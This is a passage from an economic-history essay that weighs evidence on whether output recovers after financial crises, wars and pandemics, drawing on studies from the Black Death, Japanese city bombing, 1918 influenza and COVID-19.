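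How researchers classify events also changes the results. Mueller (2012), in a comment also titled *Growth Dynamics*, found that Cerra and Saxena had miscoded civil wars and so misrepresented their effect. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduced output by 18 percent, more than any other type of crisis in their study.

On average, disasters recur faster than countries recover from them. The long dataset has 180 disasters in 5,643 country-years, or about one per country every 31 years, while the average recovery takes more than 50. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić separate out later disasters, so their half-century estimate applies to a country that isn't hit again before it recovers. But most countries had more than one disaster, including 23 of the 24 that Nakamura and colleagues studied.

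Repeated level losses can add up to what looks like a lower growth rate. Nakamura and colleagues put the chance that a country enters a disaster at 2.8 percent a year. If each disaster caused a lasting loss of 14 percent, a country's long-run growth would be about 0.4 percentage points a year lower than without disasters. Cerra and Saxena similarly argue that many poor countries have failed to catch up with rich ones because they have deeper and more frequent recessions, each of which leaves a permanent loss.

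### Seven centuries in Western Europe

Longer records might show whether losses that last for decades eventually fade. In *War, pandemics, and modern economic growth in Europe*, Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero (2022) used yearly estimates of income per person for Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden over about 700 years. They used a statistical procedure to find the dates when each country's trend changed, rather than choosing events in advance. Many of these changes came at similar times in several countries, including the mid-fourteenth century, the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars.

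They then measured how long shocks lasted in each period between breaks. On their scale, a shock at 0 disappears quickly, a shock between 0 and 1 fades more slowly the higher the number, and a shock at 1 or above never fades. This method allows for slow recoveries, which a unit root test handles badly. They conclude that the most persistent breaks came at the time of the Black Death and the world wars.

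The evidence for the world wars is consistent. All six countries score between 1.01 and 1.41 in the latest period, which begins in 1920 in Britain and between 1939 and 1962 in the other five.

The evidence for the Black Death is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They quote scores that include 1.07 for Spain and 1.24 for Sweden, but their own table gives those scores for the periods that ended around the time of the plague. For the periods that followed, Spain scores 0.96, close to permanent, while Britain, France, Italy and Sweden score between 0.20 and 0.61. They also date the start of the plague to 1346, but the breaks in Spain and Italy to about 1341, with margins of error that end in 1343. They say they cannot show that wars or pandemics caused the breaks, only that the dates coincide.

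A persistent change can also be an improvement. After the last break, trend growth rose in every country except Sweden. In Italy it rose from 0.8 to 2.3 percent a year. Bendavid and Papell found a similar pattern.

The high scores for recent decades may also come from fitting a single straight trend line to income from about 1950 to 2019. Growth in most of these countries slowed after 1973, so the line misses actual income by a wide margin for years at a time. That would make shocks look long-lasting even if each one faded fairly quickly.

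### An average loss is not a frequency

These averages don't measure how often countries recovered. An average lasting loss of 14 percent could mean that every country lost 14 percent, or that half lost 28 percent and the rest lost nothing. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić report only averages, but Nakamura and colleagues list an estimate for each of their 53 disaster episodes, so the recoveries can be counted.

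| Lasting loss of consumption | Episodes | Share of the 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a gain | 7 | 13% |
| 1 to 5 percent | 6 | 11% |
| 6 to 10 percent | 14 | 26% |
| 11 to 20 percent | 15 | 28% |
| More than 20 percent | 11 | 21% |

By this count, about one episode in eight ended on or above the old path. In six of the 53, consumption never fell 10 percent short of that path, so they hardly count as economic disasters. Of the other 47, 5 fully recovered. The median lasting loss was 10 percent, lower than the 14 percent average because a few countries had very large losses.

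These numbers are rough. Each is the middle of a range of possible values, and some are hard to believe. For example, the estimate for Mexico in 1914–18, during its revolution, is a lasting gain of 27 percent. The 53 episodes are also far from independent. Because 45 of them began in 1913–14, 1930 or 1939–40, the count mostly describes how countries fared after three worldwide shocks.

Abiad and colleagues found that seven years after a banking crisis, more than a quarter of the countries in their sample were above their earlier trend. The middle half ranged from 26 percent below trend to 6 percent above it. Some of this spread has nothing to do with the crises. They fitted each trend to years that ended three years before the crisis, so they measured the loss against a ten-year-old forecast. Such forecasts are often too high or too low, even for countries that have no crisis.

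They also found that losses after seven years tended to be larger where output had fallen more at first, where a currency crisis struck at the same time, and where investment had been high beforehand. Losses were smaller where governments had responded with spending or lower interest rates. Average income made no significant difference, although Ćorić and Škrabić Perić found much slower recoveries outside the OECD.

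In the worst disasters, the size of the initial fall is a poor guide to the lasting loss. In nine of the episodes that Nakamura and colleagues list, consumption fell more than 50 percent below its old path, and the lasting losses ranged from 7 to 56 percent. In France, consumption fell 56 percent short during the Second World War, but the lasting loss was only 7 percent. In Chile, where the economy collapsed in the 1970s and again in the early 1980s, consumption fell 58 percent short between 1972 and 1987, and the lasting loss was 56 percent.

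## Do wars leave permanent losses?

The best-known recoveries followed wars. Bombing and invasion wrecked West Germany and Japan in the 1940s, and by the 1970s both were among the richest countries. Economists have a standard explanation for why countries might recover from this kind of damage, and recent studies of several hundred wars show how often they do.

### Why war damage might heal

After a war, as after other disasters, scarce capital earns more and draws in investment until the shortfall is gone. Suppose capital earns a third of a country's income, a common assumption, and a war destroys 30 percent of it but spares people and know-how. Output falls by only about 11 percent, because workers use the remaining capital more intensively. The return on an additional machine rises by about 27 percent. Even if people save the same share of their income as before, the country slowly rebuilds.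 Savings are down 11 percent, but the capital they have to maintain is down 30 percent, so more is left for new capital. With typical rates of wear and growth, about 5 percent of the remaining shortfall closes each year, and half of it is gone after 13 years. Extra saving or foreign investment would speed this up.

A permanent loss requires damage that investment doesn't repair. If the war also left the country 10 percent less productive for good, perhaps because skilled people had fled or the courts had stopped working, output would settle about 15 percent below its old path. Ten points of that come directly from lower productivity, and the rest from the smaller capital stock that a less productive economy can support. Fear of renewed fighting has a similar effect, because investors demand a higher return and so stop rebuilding while capital is still scarce.

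Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), in a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*, simulated a war in a typical low-income country. The loss from destroyed capital faded over time when nothing else went wrong. When they also assumed that investors at home and abroad became nervous, investment stayed low for years.

### What happens to output at the war site

*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest evidence. It covers 694 cases since 1870 in which a war began on a country's own soil. About a third were wars between states, and most of the rest were civil or colonial wars. Output data exist for 206 of the 694 cases. The paper measures each war's severity by its casualties (the dead, wounded, missing and captured on all sides) as a share of the war site's prewar population.

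In a war of average intensity, with casualties equal to 2 percent of the population, output at the war site is almost 10 percent below its earlier trend by the fourth year and still about 5 percent below it in the eighth. Consumer prices peak about 20 percent above their trend. Half of these wars last two years or less, so output usually stays below trend after the fighting ends.

A few terrible wars pull this average up. Casualties in the median war were 0.15 percent of the population, less than a tenth of the average. Federle and colleagues found that losses grow roughly in proportion to casualties, which implies that the median war lowers output by less than 1 percent. The estimate of almost 10 percent is for a much bloodier war than most.

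Losses also depend on where the fighting takes place. On average, output did not fall in countries that sent soldiers to fight abroad. Countries outside the war lost about 2 percent of their output if they had been importing goods worth 3 percent of their GDP from the war site, and almost nothing if they had not traded with it. After most wars, then, the rest of the world can still trade with the damaged country and lend it money.

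Capital at the war site was more than 4 percent below trend after eight years. Productivity fell sharply at first but was back to normal after about five years, as João Monteiro (2025) points out in *Discussion of "The Price of War"*. He reasons that if output and capital are each about 5 percent down in the eighth year and productivity has recovered, labour must be about 5 percent down too. With capital earning a third of income, the missing capital explains only a third of the lost output, and the missing labour explains the rest.

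Population falls by only about 0.1 percent, so deaths can't account for the missing labour. Monteiro suggests that fewer people look for work, that skilled people emigrate, and that those who stay have missed out on training. A weakness of his calculation is that Federle and colleagues had output data for 206 war sites but capital and productivity data for only 40, which came from a database of advanced countries. Some of the apparent shortage of labour could therefore be lower productivity in poorer countries, which that database doesn't cover.

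The damage to institutions may matter more in the long run. Media freedom, judicial independence, the fairness of elections and a broader measure of institutional quality all declined at the war site. Federle and colleagues describe these declines as persistent, but their measurements also cover only eight years. If less independent courts and less fair elections reduce productivity slowly, most of the harm would come after that period.

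The evidence that war caused these losses is stronger for wars between states than for civil and colonial wars. Growth was already slowing before the average civil or colonial war, so some of the later loss might have happened anyway. There was no such slowdown before wars between states. Federle and colleagues read the historical record of each of these interstate wars and dropped six that a short-term economic slump seems to have helped cause. The results barely changed, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the wars caused the fall in output.

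### Why earlier drafts gave 20 and 30 percent

Two drafts of the same paper reported much larger losses, and people still quote those figures. The estimates differ because the researchers counted different wars and weighted them differently.

The June 2024 draft of *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2024) reported a fall in output of more than 30 percent. It covered only wars between states, and only the 96 war sites with at least 10,000 casualties, 38 of which had economic data. The September draft added smaller wars between states, bringing the total to 224 war sites, and found an average fall of 20 percent. It counted each war equally, regardless of casualties. The published version added civil and colonial wars, which are usually less intense, and scaled the loss to casualties.

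These estimates are consistent with one another. Casualties in the average war between states were 3.5 percent of the population. If a war with 2 percent casualties lowers output by almost 10 percent, one with 3.5 percent should lower it by about 17 percent, close to the September figure.

| Estimate | Wars included | Fall in output at the war site | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federle and colleagues, June 2024 | Between states, at least 10,000 casualties | About 30% after five years | 20% in year 8, recovery incomplete after 16 years |
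| Federle and colleagues, September 2024 | All wars between states | 20% | Not compared here |
| Federle and colleagues, 2026 | All wars, scaled to average casualties | Almost 10% after four years | 5% in year 8, back on trend after about 12 years |
| Balima and colleagues, 2026 | Wars since 1946, mostly within states | 7% after five years | 11% after ten years |

### Does the gap close?

The main charts in the published paper by Federle and colleagues stop eight years after the war begins, with output still below trend. In an additional check over a longer period, output returned to trend after about 12 years. That is far quicker than the half-century in the pooled estimates for economic disasters in general. Part of the reason is that a list of economic disasters leaves out mild cases, while a list of wars includes many that did little economic harm. For the large wars in the June 2024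 draft, output had still not fully recovered after 16 years, and the researchers could not rule out a permanent loss.

In the IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Conflicts and Recovery* (2026), Balima and colleagues compared countries where a war broke out with countries at peace and found no sign of recovery in the first ten years. Output was about 3 percent lower in the first year and 7 percent lower by the fifth, twice the loss they estimated for a banking crisis. The online annex to their chapter estimates a loss of 11 percent after ten years, with a plausible range of 5 to 17 percent. Two other versions of the calculation give about 14 percent.

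In one study, output is nearly back on trend after a decade, while in the other it is falling further behind. I see three likely reasons for the difference.

First, the datasets cover different wars. Federle and colleagues used data going back to 1870 for 60 countries that produce about nine-tenths of world output. The IMF data begin in 1946 and include nearly all countries, so they contain many more civil wars in poor states. According to the IMF annex, civil wars cause longer-lasting losses than wars between states.

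The researchers also estimated the old path differently. Federle and colleagues compared each country with its own long-run trend, which, as in the pooled estimates, counts the post-war boom as recovery. They found similar results using separate trends for the periods before and after the wars, but that check covered only eight years. Balima and colleagues compared countries at war with countries at peace in the same years, which removes any boom that both groups shared.

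Finally, both studies count years from the start of a war. Some countries are still fighting ten years later, or are fighting again. The ten-year loss in the IMF data is therefore partly due to continued or renewed fighting, so it doesn't show how well countries recover once peace comes.

### When the fighting resumes

To study recovery, Balima and colleagues tracked output from the end of the fighting. In about 40 percent of cases since the Second World War, fighting resumed within five years, and in those cases output did not recover.

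Where peace lasted, output rose by about 3.9 percent over five years relative to countries that had not been at war, recovering about half of the earlier loss. At that pace, countries would regain most of the rest in about another five years, but the estimates cover only the first five years and are already imprecise by the fifth.

The recovery came from labour, as soldiers went back to civilian jobs and refugees gradually came home, although many refugees had still not returned after several years of peace. Capital and productivity grew no faster than in countries that had not fought, so on average there was no investment boom of the kind the textbook account predicts.

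This needs explaining, because capital was scarce and should have earned high returns. Monteiro offers three reasons why investors might stay away. Banks lend less when the buildings and land offered as collateral have lost value. Wartime inflation weakens the currency, which makes foreign loans more expensive to repay. A weak currency also raises the price of imported machinery, which a country needs most when rebuilding. Firm-level data fit the first explanation. Balima and colleagues found that firms with weak finances remained short of capital after a war, while exporters and firms with strong balance sheets did better.

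Renewed fighting surely prevents recovery, but the causation probably runs both ways. Countries that relapsed into war tended to have slower growth, higher inflation and larger government deficits, and they received less aid. Federle and colleagues found that slow growth helps to predict civil and colonial wars. A weak recovery can therefore lead to another war, which weakens the economy further, a cycle economists call a conflict trap. Wars within states are more likely to restart than wars between them, perhaps because rival groups inside a country find it harder to make a peace agreement that both sides trust.

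Some countries escape the trap quickly. Balima and colleagues examined six fast recoveries, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cambodia, Côte d'Ivoire, Nepal, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. Average growth in the first five years of peace ranged from 4.5 percent a year in Nepal to 24.5 percent in Bosnia. All six brought inflation down, and all but Nepal had a large part of their debts written off. Rwanda's output fell by 42 percent in 1994, the year of the genocide. Its growth was only about 3 percent five years later, but was 6 to 9 percent a year after that.

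These cases show that a poor country can rebound from a terrible civil war. They don't show that debt relief or low inflation caused the recovery, because the researchers chose countries that had recovered. High growth rates after a collapse overstate the recovery. An economy that has lost 42 percent of its output has to grow by 72 percent to return to its old level.

### Bombed cities in Japan

The strongest evidence that places recover from physical destruction comes from cities. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), used the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War to test theories of what determines city size. If cities grow at random, a city that loses half its people should stay smaller permanently. If cities grow because firms and workers gather where others already are, a large enough shock could push a city into permanent decline. If geography determines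 city size, people should come back, because the harbour, river or plain that attracted them is still there.

Most of the Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War returned to their earlier place in the ranking of city sizes within about 15 years. The bombing was one of the most powerful shocks to city sizes on record, so this recovery is strong evidence against the theory that cities grow randomly, which implies that such shocks have permanent effects. Davis and Weinstein also traced regional population over 8,000 years and found that the densely settled parts of Japan have changed very little. The rankings of regions by population density in 725 and 1998 have a correlation of 0.71.

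Hiroshima recovered even faster. The atomic bomb destroyed the city centre and spared the outskirts, but within five years people and businesses were spread across the city much as they had been before the war.

The evidence from cities is less informative about countries than it first seems. Davis and Weinstein measured the size of Japanese cities relative to one another, so the ranking would have been the same if every city had ended up a third poorer. A bombed city can also draw on the rest of the country for people, money and materials, while a country has to find these at home or abroad. The evidence does show that destroying buildings, even on an enormous scale, doesn't by itself keep people away.

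A city's recovery can also hide lasting harm to parts of it. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a post on the political economy blog Broadstreet, reports that the areas of Tokyo hit hardest by the firebombing still had slightly worse social and economic outcomes decades later, although the city as a whole boomed. Survivors can suffer lasting harm too, little of which shows up in GDP. Balima and colleagues used surveys of people aged 50 and over in 41 countries and found that those who had lived through more years of war had worse physical and mental health and did worse on tests of memory and reasoning.

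### West Germany and Japan after 1945

Whole countries have rebuilt too. Balima and colleagues name Germany, Japan and Vietnam as places that rapidly replaced their physical capital after massive destruction. People usually cite these countries as examples of full recovery, so it matters how much of their later growth was recovery.

Growth from rebuilding should slow as an economy approaches its old path, because capital becomes less scarce. But Japan's boom lasted until the early 1970s, long after the country had passed its pre-war trend, so rebuilding can explain the early years of the boom but not most of the later ones.

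Catch-up is the usual explanation for the rest. Japan and much of Western Europe lagged well behind the United States in technology, and after the war they could import American machines and methods and sell to a growing world market. That growth might have come without the war, in which case regaining the pre-war trend was not a full recovery. But if defeat and occupation removed obstacles to growth, for instance through the land reform that American occupiers imposed on Japan, then part of the boom was a consequence of the war. Sweden, which stayed neutral in both world wars, was the only one of the six countries in the seven-century study discussed earlier that did not move to a faster trend, which fits the idea of a rebound. But Spain also stayed out of the Second World War and its trend did speed up, though it had fought a civil war in the 1930s.

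The Marshall Plan, which sent American money to Western Europe from 1948, could have paid for only a small part of the rebuilding. It typically came to a few percent of a recipient's output a year, while Bosnia and Rwanda received about 20 percent of GDP a year in aid in their first five years of peace. The American aid may have mattered more at the start, when countries were short of the dollars they needed for food, fuel and machinery.

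How well a country can use aid probably matters more than the amount. Across developing countries, Balima and colleagues found that aid projects were more successful the longer peace had lasted, and that aid did more for local economies where governance had improved. West Germany and Japan had experienced officials, skilled workers and firms that had run modern industries before the war. They also had peace, with no war on their territory since 1946 according to the IMF annex.

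East Germany is a useful comparison because it came out of the same war with a similar workforce. The Soviet Union stripped many of its factories as reparations, and it then spent four decades under a communist government. When the two states reunited in 1990, the East was far poorer than the West. The war alone can't explain that gap, and events after the war decided which half of Germany recovered fully.

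Vietnam was much poorer than Germany or Japan when its war with the United States ended, so rapid rebuilding doesn't require an advanced economy. But it fought Cambodia and China soon afterwards, and in the IMF data its lasting peace begins only in 1988. By then the government had begun the market reforms that most people credit for the country's later growth. Vietnam's boom, like Japan's, went far beyond repairing war damage.

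### How sure we can be after ten years

An economy is most likely to recover from a war between states if the war ends for good and leaves behind a working government and a skilled population. On the evidence so far, output in such a country is likely to return to its prewar path within 10 to 20 years, though a very destructive war will put recovery toward the long end of that range or beyond. Recovery is less likely after civil wars in poor countries. Many restart, and the average loss is still growing after ten years.

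Estimates of a war's lasting effect quickly become less reliable as the years pass, because small errors in the assumed prewar trend add up. If the assumed growth rate is off by half a percentage point a year, the estimate is off by about 6 percent after 12 years, which is as large as the gap researchers are trying to measure. So the finding that output returns to trend about 12 years after the average war is compatible with a lasting loss of several percent or with no loss.

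A very large loss would still be visible. If a war left a country permanently 30 percent poorer, an error of half a percentage point a year would take decades to hide it. But the data contain few wars that severe, and because they begin in 1870, they leave out one of the most important, Paraguay's disastrous war against Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, which ended that year.

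## Do pandemics leave permanent marks?

Wars destroy buildings and machines, which investment can replace. A pandemic kills people but leaves their fields, houses and tools intact, so each survivor has more to work with. Only births and migration can restore the population, and recovery through births usually takes much longer than rebuilding a factory.

The Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347 and killed about a fifth of humanity or more, comes closest to a pure loss of people. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, put Europe's death rate at about 40 percent, a cautious figure since some estimates reach 60 percent. Death rates varied enormously, even within northern Italy. The plague killed about 80 percent of people in Trento and 45 percent in nearby Verona, but far fewer in Milan. A city's size, density and access to trade did little to predict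 its death rate, so economists can compare badly hit places with less affected ones almost as if the deaths had been assigned at random.

### How a Malthusian economy recovers

Only about a tenth of Europeans lived in towns in the fourteenth century, and most of the rest lived off the land. The Black Death killed about 40 percent of Europeans but left as much land as before. The survivors could abandon the poorest fields and work the best ones, so each person produced more. Landlords with empty farms had to compete for workers, which pushed wages up and rents down.

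In a Malthusian economy this prosperity is temporary. People with higher wages can afford to marry earlier, raise more children and eat well enough to survive bad harvests. As the population grows, families move back onto poorer land, and each additional worker produces less than the last. Wages fall until births match deaths again. Technology improves very slowly, so the old growth path is almost flat, and both population and income end up close to where they started.

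The size of the temporary gain depends mostly on how much of a country's income comes from land and other natural resources. Jedwab and colleagues use a formula by the economists David Weil and Joshua Wilde. If that share is φ and population falls from L₀ to L₁, income per person is multiplied by

(1 − φ + φ × √(L₀ / L₁))²

This version assumes that labour and capital can replace land fairly easily, and that people have had time to adjust how much capital they use. In poor countries today φ is about 0.3, so halving the population would make the survivors 26 percent richer. For the Black Death to have raised incomes by half, φ must have been about 0.75. If land was much harder to replace, as Wilde estimated for England before the Industrial Revolution, the required φ rises only to about 0.8.

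### Wages and incomes after 1348

The plague first caused chaos. Crops rotted in the fields and builders stopped work. In England, where the disease arrived in 1348, real wages (wages adjusted for prices) fell by about 20 percent in two years. Prices rose by 27 percent over the same period, while a law of 1349 held wages down. Output per person fell by 6 percent in the first year.

Malthusian forces then pushed up English real wages, though more slowly than the number of deaths would suggest. Wages rose until the middle of the fifteenth century and fell again as the population recovered. By one estimate they roughly doubled, while the return on land fell from about 8 to 5 percent. Output per person rose much less. The plague had disrupted the wool trade and other markets, and people may also have chosen to work less. England had 20 to 27 non-Sunday holidays a year before 1348 and about 40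 a century later. But the historian John Hatcher doubts that labourers were working less by choice. He thinks many could not find steady work at the high daily rates in the records.

Other regions responded differently. In northern Italy, wages and output per person rose by similar amounts over the next fifty years. In Spain, output per person fell and stayed down, even though the plague killed a smaller share of the population. Spain already had plentiful land and few people, so losing more people brought little benefit and broke up the markets that had made specialisation possible.

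### How long the cities took to refill

In *Pandemics and Cities* (2020), Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama followed 165 cities that were home to about 60 percent of western Europe's urban population. For every 10 percentage points of extra plague mortality, a city was about 8.7 percent smaller by 1400, so most of the extra loss remained fifty years after the plague. After another century or so, the difference between badly hit and lightly hit cities had disappeared, and the average city had regained its pre-plague population.

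The recovery came mostly from migration. Medieval towns generally had more deaths than births, so they could not have regrown without newcomers. Workers moved to the places where labour was scarcest and wages highest, so in England villagers abandoned more settlements in the counties where fewer people had died. In a column on the economics site VoxEU, the three economists add that the countryside around badly hit cities recovered about a century after the cities did.

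Some cities never recovered from the Black Death. Winchester had between 5,000 and 8,000 people before the plague and only 3,000 in 1377, and it remained a minor town. Hamburg and Liège, however, grew rapidly. The cities that recovered best had a coast, a river, good farmland or a place on an old Roman road. The same kinds of lasting advantage drew people back to Japan's bombed cities, but those cities regained their size ranking in about 15 years, while Europe's took more than a century.

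The evidence from individual cities is patchy. Jedwab and colleagues cite Florence in one part of their review as a city that regained its population within thirty years, and in another part as one that did not do so for many centuries. Their statistical results depend on population estimates at hundred-year intervals, so they can't show exactly when a city recovered.

A comparison between cities also can't show when Europe as a whole recovered, because migrants who repopulated one place reduced the population of another. England had about 5 million people in 1300 and about 3 million in 1500. If population grew by 0.5 percent a year, it would recover from a single loss of 40 percent in about a century, but the plague kept returning for more than two centuries. In many parts of Europe, population kept falling until about 1450. Later outbreaks therefore caused part of the delay, and we can't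 tell from the data how fast Europe would have recovered from the first one alone.

Some of the plague's lasting damage came from how people reacted to it. Many blamed Jews, and about half of Europe's Jewish communities were destroyed or driven out. Jedwab and colleagues report that cities that attacked their Jewish residents had about 30 percent slower population growth in each later century than cities that protected them. Many Jews were merchants, bankers and doctors, so the cities that attacked them lost skills and trading links that migrants from the countryside could not easily replace.

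### Did the plague help Europe grow?

Some economists think the plague permanently raised incomes in Europe. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth built the best-known model of how this could have happened. After the plague raises wages, workers spend a larger share of their income on manufactured goods, which towns produce, so towns grow. Death rates stay high because towns are unhealthy, plague keeps returning and wars are common. These early deaths keep the population from growing back enough to push wages down to their old level, so incomes in the model stay high only as long as death rates do.

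Their second explanation for why the benefits lasted longest in the northwest is that women there married later. With too few workers to plough the fields, English landlords turned grain land over to sheep. Women could earn more tending animals than ploughing, so they had a reason to work longer before marrying. Few children were born outside marriage, and each two-year delay meant about one fewer child per woman. With fewer births, population growth took longer to erase the wage gains.

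Other research has weakened the marriage argument. Tracy Dennison and Sheilagh Ogilvie pointed out that late marriage was also common in parts of central Europe that stagnated. Judith Bennett found that poorer people in England already followed much the same pattern a century before the plague.

The timing is a problem for the wider claim, because England's output per person began its permanent rise in the seventeenth century, about three hundred years after the plague and after much else had changed. Northern Italy had perhaps the richest economy in the world before 1348, and its incomes also rose after the plague. But they began to fall when population recovered in the sixteenth century and kept falling until the nineteenth, and the Netherlands and England overtook northern Italy.

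Countries that lost more people to the plague became more urban. Jedwab and colleagues estimate that, across 15 European countries, a death rate of 40 percent went with an urban share 6 to 10 percentage points higher by 1750. But Europe's urban share rose by only about 5 points between 1300 and 1750, compared with 25 points between 1750 and 1910. Even if the plague caused all of the earlier increase, that increase was a small step toward an industrial economy.

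Institutions may explain more of the difference between regions than the number of deaths. In western Europe, serfdom (which tied peasants to a lord's land) declined sharply between 1300 and 1500, as workers used their new bargaining power to leave for better pay. In eastern Europe, lords imposed serfdom or made it stricter after 1500. Scarce labour gives workers more bargaining power but also gives landlords a stronger reason to coerce them, so the outcome depends on whether workers or landlords prevail. The plague may well have helped northwestern Europe grow, but it can't have been enough on its own, or Spain and Italy would have grown too.

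### Italy after the plague of 1629 to 1630

Almost three centuries later, plague killed about two million people in northern Italy, 30 to 35 percent of the population. This time the cities did not fully recover. Alfani and Percoco (2019), in *Plague and long‐term development*, collected death rates for 56 Italian cities and found that the plague had moved the worst-hit ones to a lower growth path. Alfani (2019), summarising the article for the Economic History Society, wrote that the effects lasted until 1800. The share of northern Italians living in cities of more than 5,000 people fell from about 20.4 percent in 1600 to 16.1 percent in 1700.

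An earlier draft by Alfani and Percoco, which covered 49 cities, had a more hopeful result. Cities that suffered only the plague of 1629–30 recovered quickly, and the lasting decline was in cities that had also suffered an epidemic in 1575–77. The published article attributes lasting damage to the 1629–30 plague itself. This change is a reason for caution about how much harm a single epidemic did, but in both versions some cities never returned to their old path.

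Alfani thinks the plague of 1630 lowered productivity and came at the worst possible time, when Italian manufacturers were already losing ground to competitors in northern Europe. It struck villages as well as cities across a wide area, which left fewer people in the countryside to move to the towns. The rest of Europe suffered nothing comparable in that century, so Italy's competitors were free to take over its markets, whereas in 1348 they had lost workers and customers too.

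Incomes in northern Italy had been falling since the previous century, so some of the decline might have happened without the plague. This makes the fall in the urban share an unreliable measure of the plague's damage. Comparing cities gives better evidence, because badly hit and lightly hit cities faced much the same foreign competition.

### Returns to capital after pandemics and wars

Interest rates provide another way to compare pandemics with wars. Suppose capital earns a third of a country's income, and a pandemic kills 40 percent of the workers but destroys no capital. Each surviving worker has two-thirds more capital to use, so output per worker rises by about 19 percent. But the return on an additional machine falls by about 29 percent, because fewer workers are left to operate it. Destroying capital, as wars do, raises the return.

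Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2021), in *Longer-run economic consequences of pandemics*, studied European interest rates after 19 pandemics since the fourteenth century, each of which killed at least 100,000 people. Their main measure was the natural rate of interest, which is the inflation-adjusted return on safe loans at which saving matches investment and prices stay stable. Twenty years after a pandemic, this rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. After 40 years it was still about 1 point lower, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

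They also compared pandemics with wars that killed at least 20,000 soldiers in a year. Their data on wars begin in 1495, so the Black Death does not affect these results.

| Average change after 20 years, 1495–2018 | After a pandemic | After a war |
|---|---|---|
| Natural rate of interest in Europe | 1.3 points lower | 0.6 points higher |
| Real wages in Britain | 7% higher | About the same |
| Output per person in England | 5% higher | 1% lower, too small to distinguish from zero |

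War had little effect on English output probably because England was seldom the war site.

The results for interest rates hold up well to several checks. They barely change when Jordà and colleagues leave out the Black Death and the 1918 influenza, and they disappear when they assign the 19 pandemics to random dates. But their method treats every pandemic as the same size, even though the list includes the influenzas of 1957, 1968 and 2009, which killed too small a share of the workforce to make labour scarce. If interest rates fell after those, the cause must have been something else, such as people saving more out of fear.

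One economist, who studied 33 countries between 1252 and 2016, instead used the share of people who died. For each 1 percent of the population that a pandemic killed, output per person was about 0.3 percent higher after 18 years, when the gain peaked, and part of the gain remained after 40 years. The peak gain is close to what Weil and Wilde's formula predicts for an economy in which land and resources earn 30 percent of income. In Britain, total output and population were both still below their pre-pandemic paths after 40 years, even though output per person had risen.

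Effects varied widely around the average. Pandemics raised incomes in Britain and France, had almost no effect in Italy, and mostly lowered incomes in Spain and Portugal. The gain was clear before 1500 but disappeared between 1500 and 1815, when plague had become a familiar danger and governments had begun to impose quarantines. The lasting damage in Italy after 1630 is consistent with this change. On this evidence, survivors of a pandemic cannot generally expect income per person to rise.

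### The 1918 influenza

The influenza of 1918 to 1920 was the deadliest pandemic of the industrial age. Jedwab and colleagues cite estimates that it killed 3 to 5 percent of the world's people, although other estimates are nearer 2 percent. Most epidemics are hardest on people who are already weak, so average productivity among the survivors tends to rise. The 1918 influenza was unusual because, along with the very young and the old, it also killed many adults of around 30, who were at the start of their most productive years.

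Economists disagree about how the 1918 influenza affected output. Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng estimated that it lowered output per person by about 6 percent in a typical country. Studies comparing regions within a country have found anything from a large loss to a gain. The study of 33 countries suggests an implausibly large gain from pandemics after 1815, about 5 percent for each 1 percent of the population killed, and the 1918 influenza accounts for most of that gain.

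The First World War is the main reason the pandemic's economic effect is hard to measure. The pandemic began in the war's final year, and European economies then grew quickly as they recovered from the fighting. The 33-country study records only whether a country was at war, not how destructive the war was, so its estimate of the influenza's effect probably includes growth that came from peace. The Great Depression began about ten years later and obscures any longer effect. We can't rule out a lasting loss of a few percent, but nobody has clearly shown one.

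### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed at most a few tenths of 1 percent of humanity, and most of the dead were past working age, so it did not make workers scarce as the Black Death did. Illness, fear and the closure of workplaces and borders reduced output. Output per person fell by nearly 4 percent worldwide in 2020 and fell in almost 90 percent of countries.

World output per person has nearly returned to its pre-pandemic path. The World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026) finds that in 2025 it was only about 1 percent below an extension of its 2010 to 2019 trend. Five years after the 2009 recession, the gap was about six times as large. This fits the earlier evidence that financial crises leave unusually long-lasting losses, since COVID-19 did not begin with a banking collapse.

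Rich countries account for most of that recovery. As a group they were almost back on trend by 2025, while developing countries were about 4 percent below theirs. In more than a quarter of developing countries, people were still poorer on average than in 2019. The same was true of nearly 60 percent of the countries the World Bank classes as fragile or in conflict. Rich governments could afford to spend heavily for longer, but developing countries began the pandemic with large debts. Their average government debt rose from about 54 percent of GDP in 2019 to more than 70 percent in 2024.

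Some of that 4 percent gap may not be due to the virus. Growth in many developing countries had already slowed during the 2010s, so extending the average for the whole decade probably sets the pre-pandemic trend too high. Later shocks also affected the figures, including the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Results for individual economies vary more. In a chart on the data site Voronoi, based on IMF figures from April 2025, total output in the United States is about 4 points above its earlier projected path, while the euro area is 2.8 points below and China is 7.4 points below. The disease reached all three, so it can't by itself explain such different results. Energy prices hurt Europe, and China's growth was already slowing before 2020.

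The pandemic might also have slowed growth itself, which would matter more in the long run. The United Nations' economic department (UN DESA, 2026) forecasts world growth of 2.7 percent for 2026, compared with an average of 3.2 percent in the 2010s, and warns that the slower rate could persist. If it did, total output would be about 5 percent below its old path after ten years. But the department blames weak investment, high debt and tight government budgets, only some of which come from the pandemic. World population is also growing more slowly than in the 2010s, which lowers total growth without making people poorer.

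### When the economy is not Malthusian

Neither of the last two pandemics shows what would happen if a modern economy lost 40 percent of its people. Weil and Wilde's formula gives a rough idea of how the result would depend on the importance of land and natural resources. The 5 percent share for a rich country in the table is my assumption, and the calculation again allows time for capital to adjust.

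| Share of income from land and resources | Income per survivor | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent (a possible figure for medieval Europe) | 48% higher | 11% lower |
| 30 percent (poor countries today) | 18% higher | 29% lower |
| 5 percent (a rich country) | 3% higher | 38% lower |

In a rich country, the survivors would gain almost nothing in the long run. They would have more machines and buildings per person at first, but they would not replace all of them as they wore out. Total output would fall nearly in proportion to the number of deaths.

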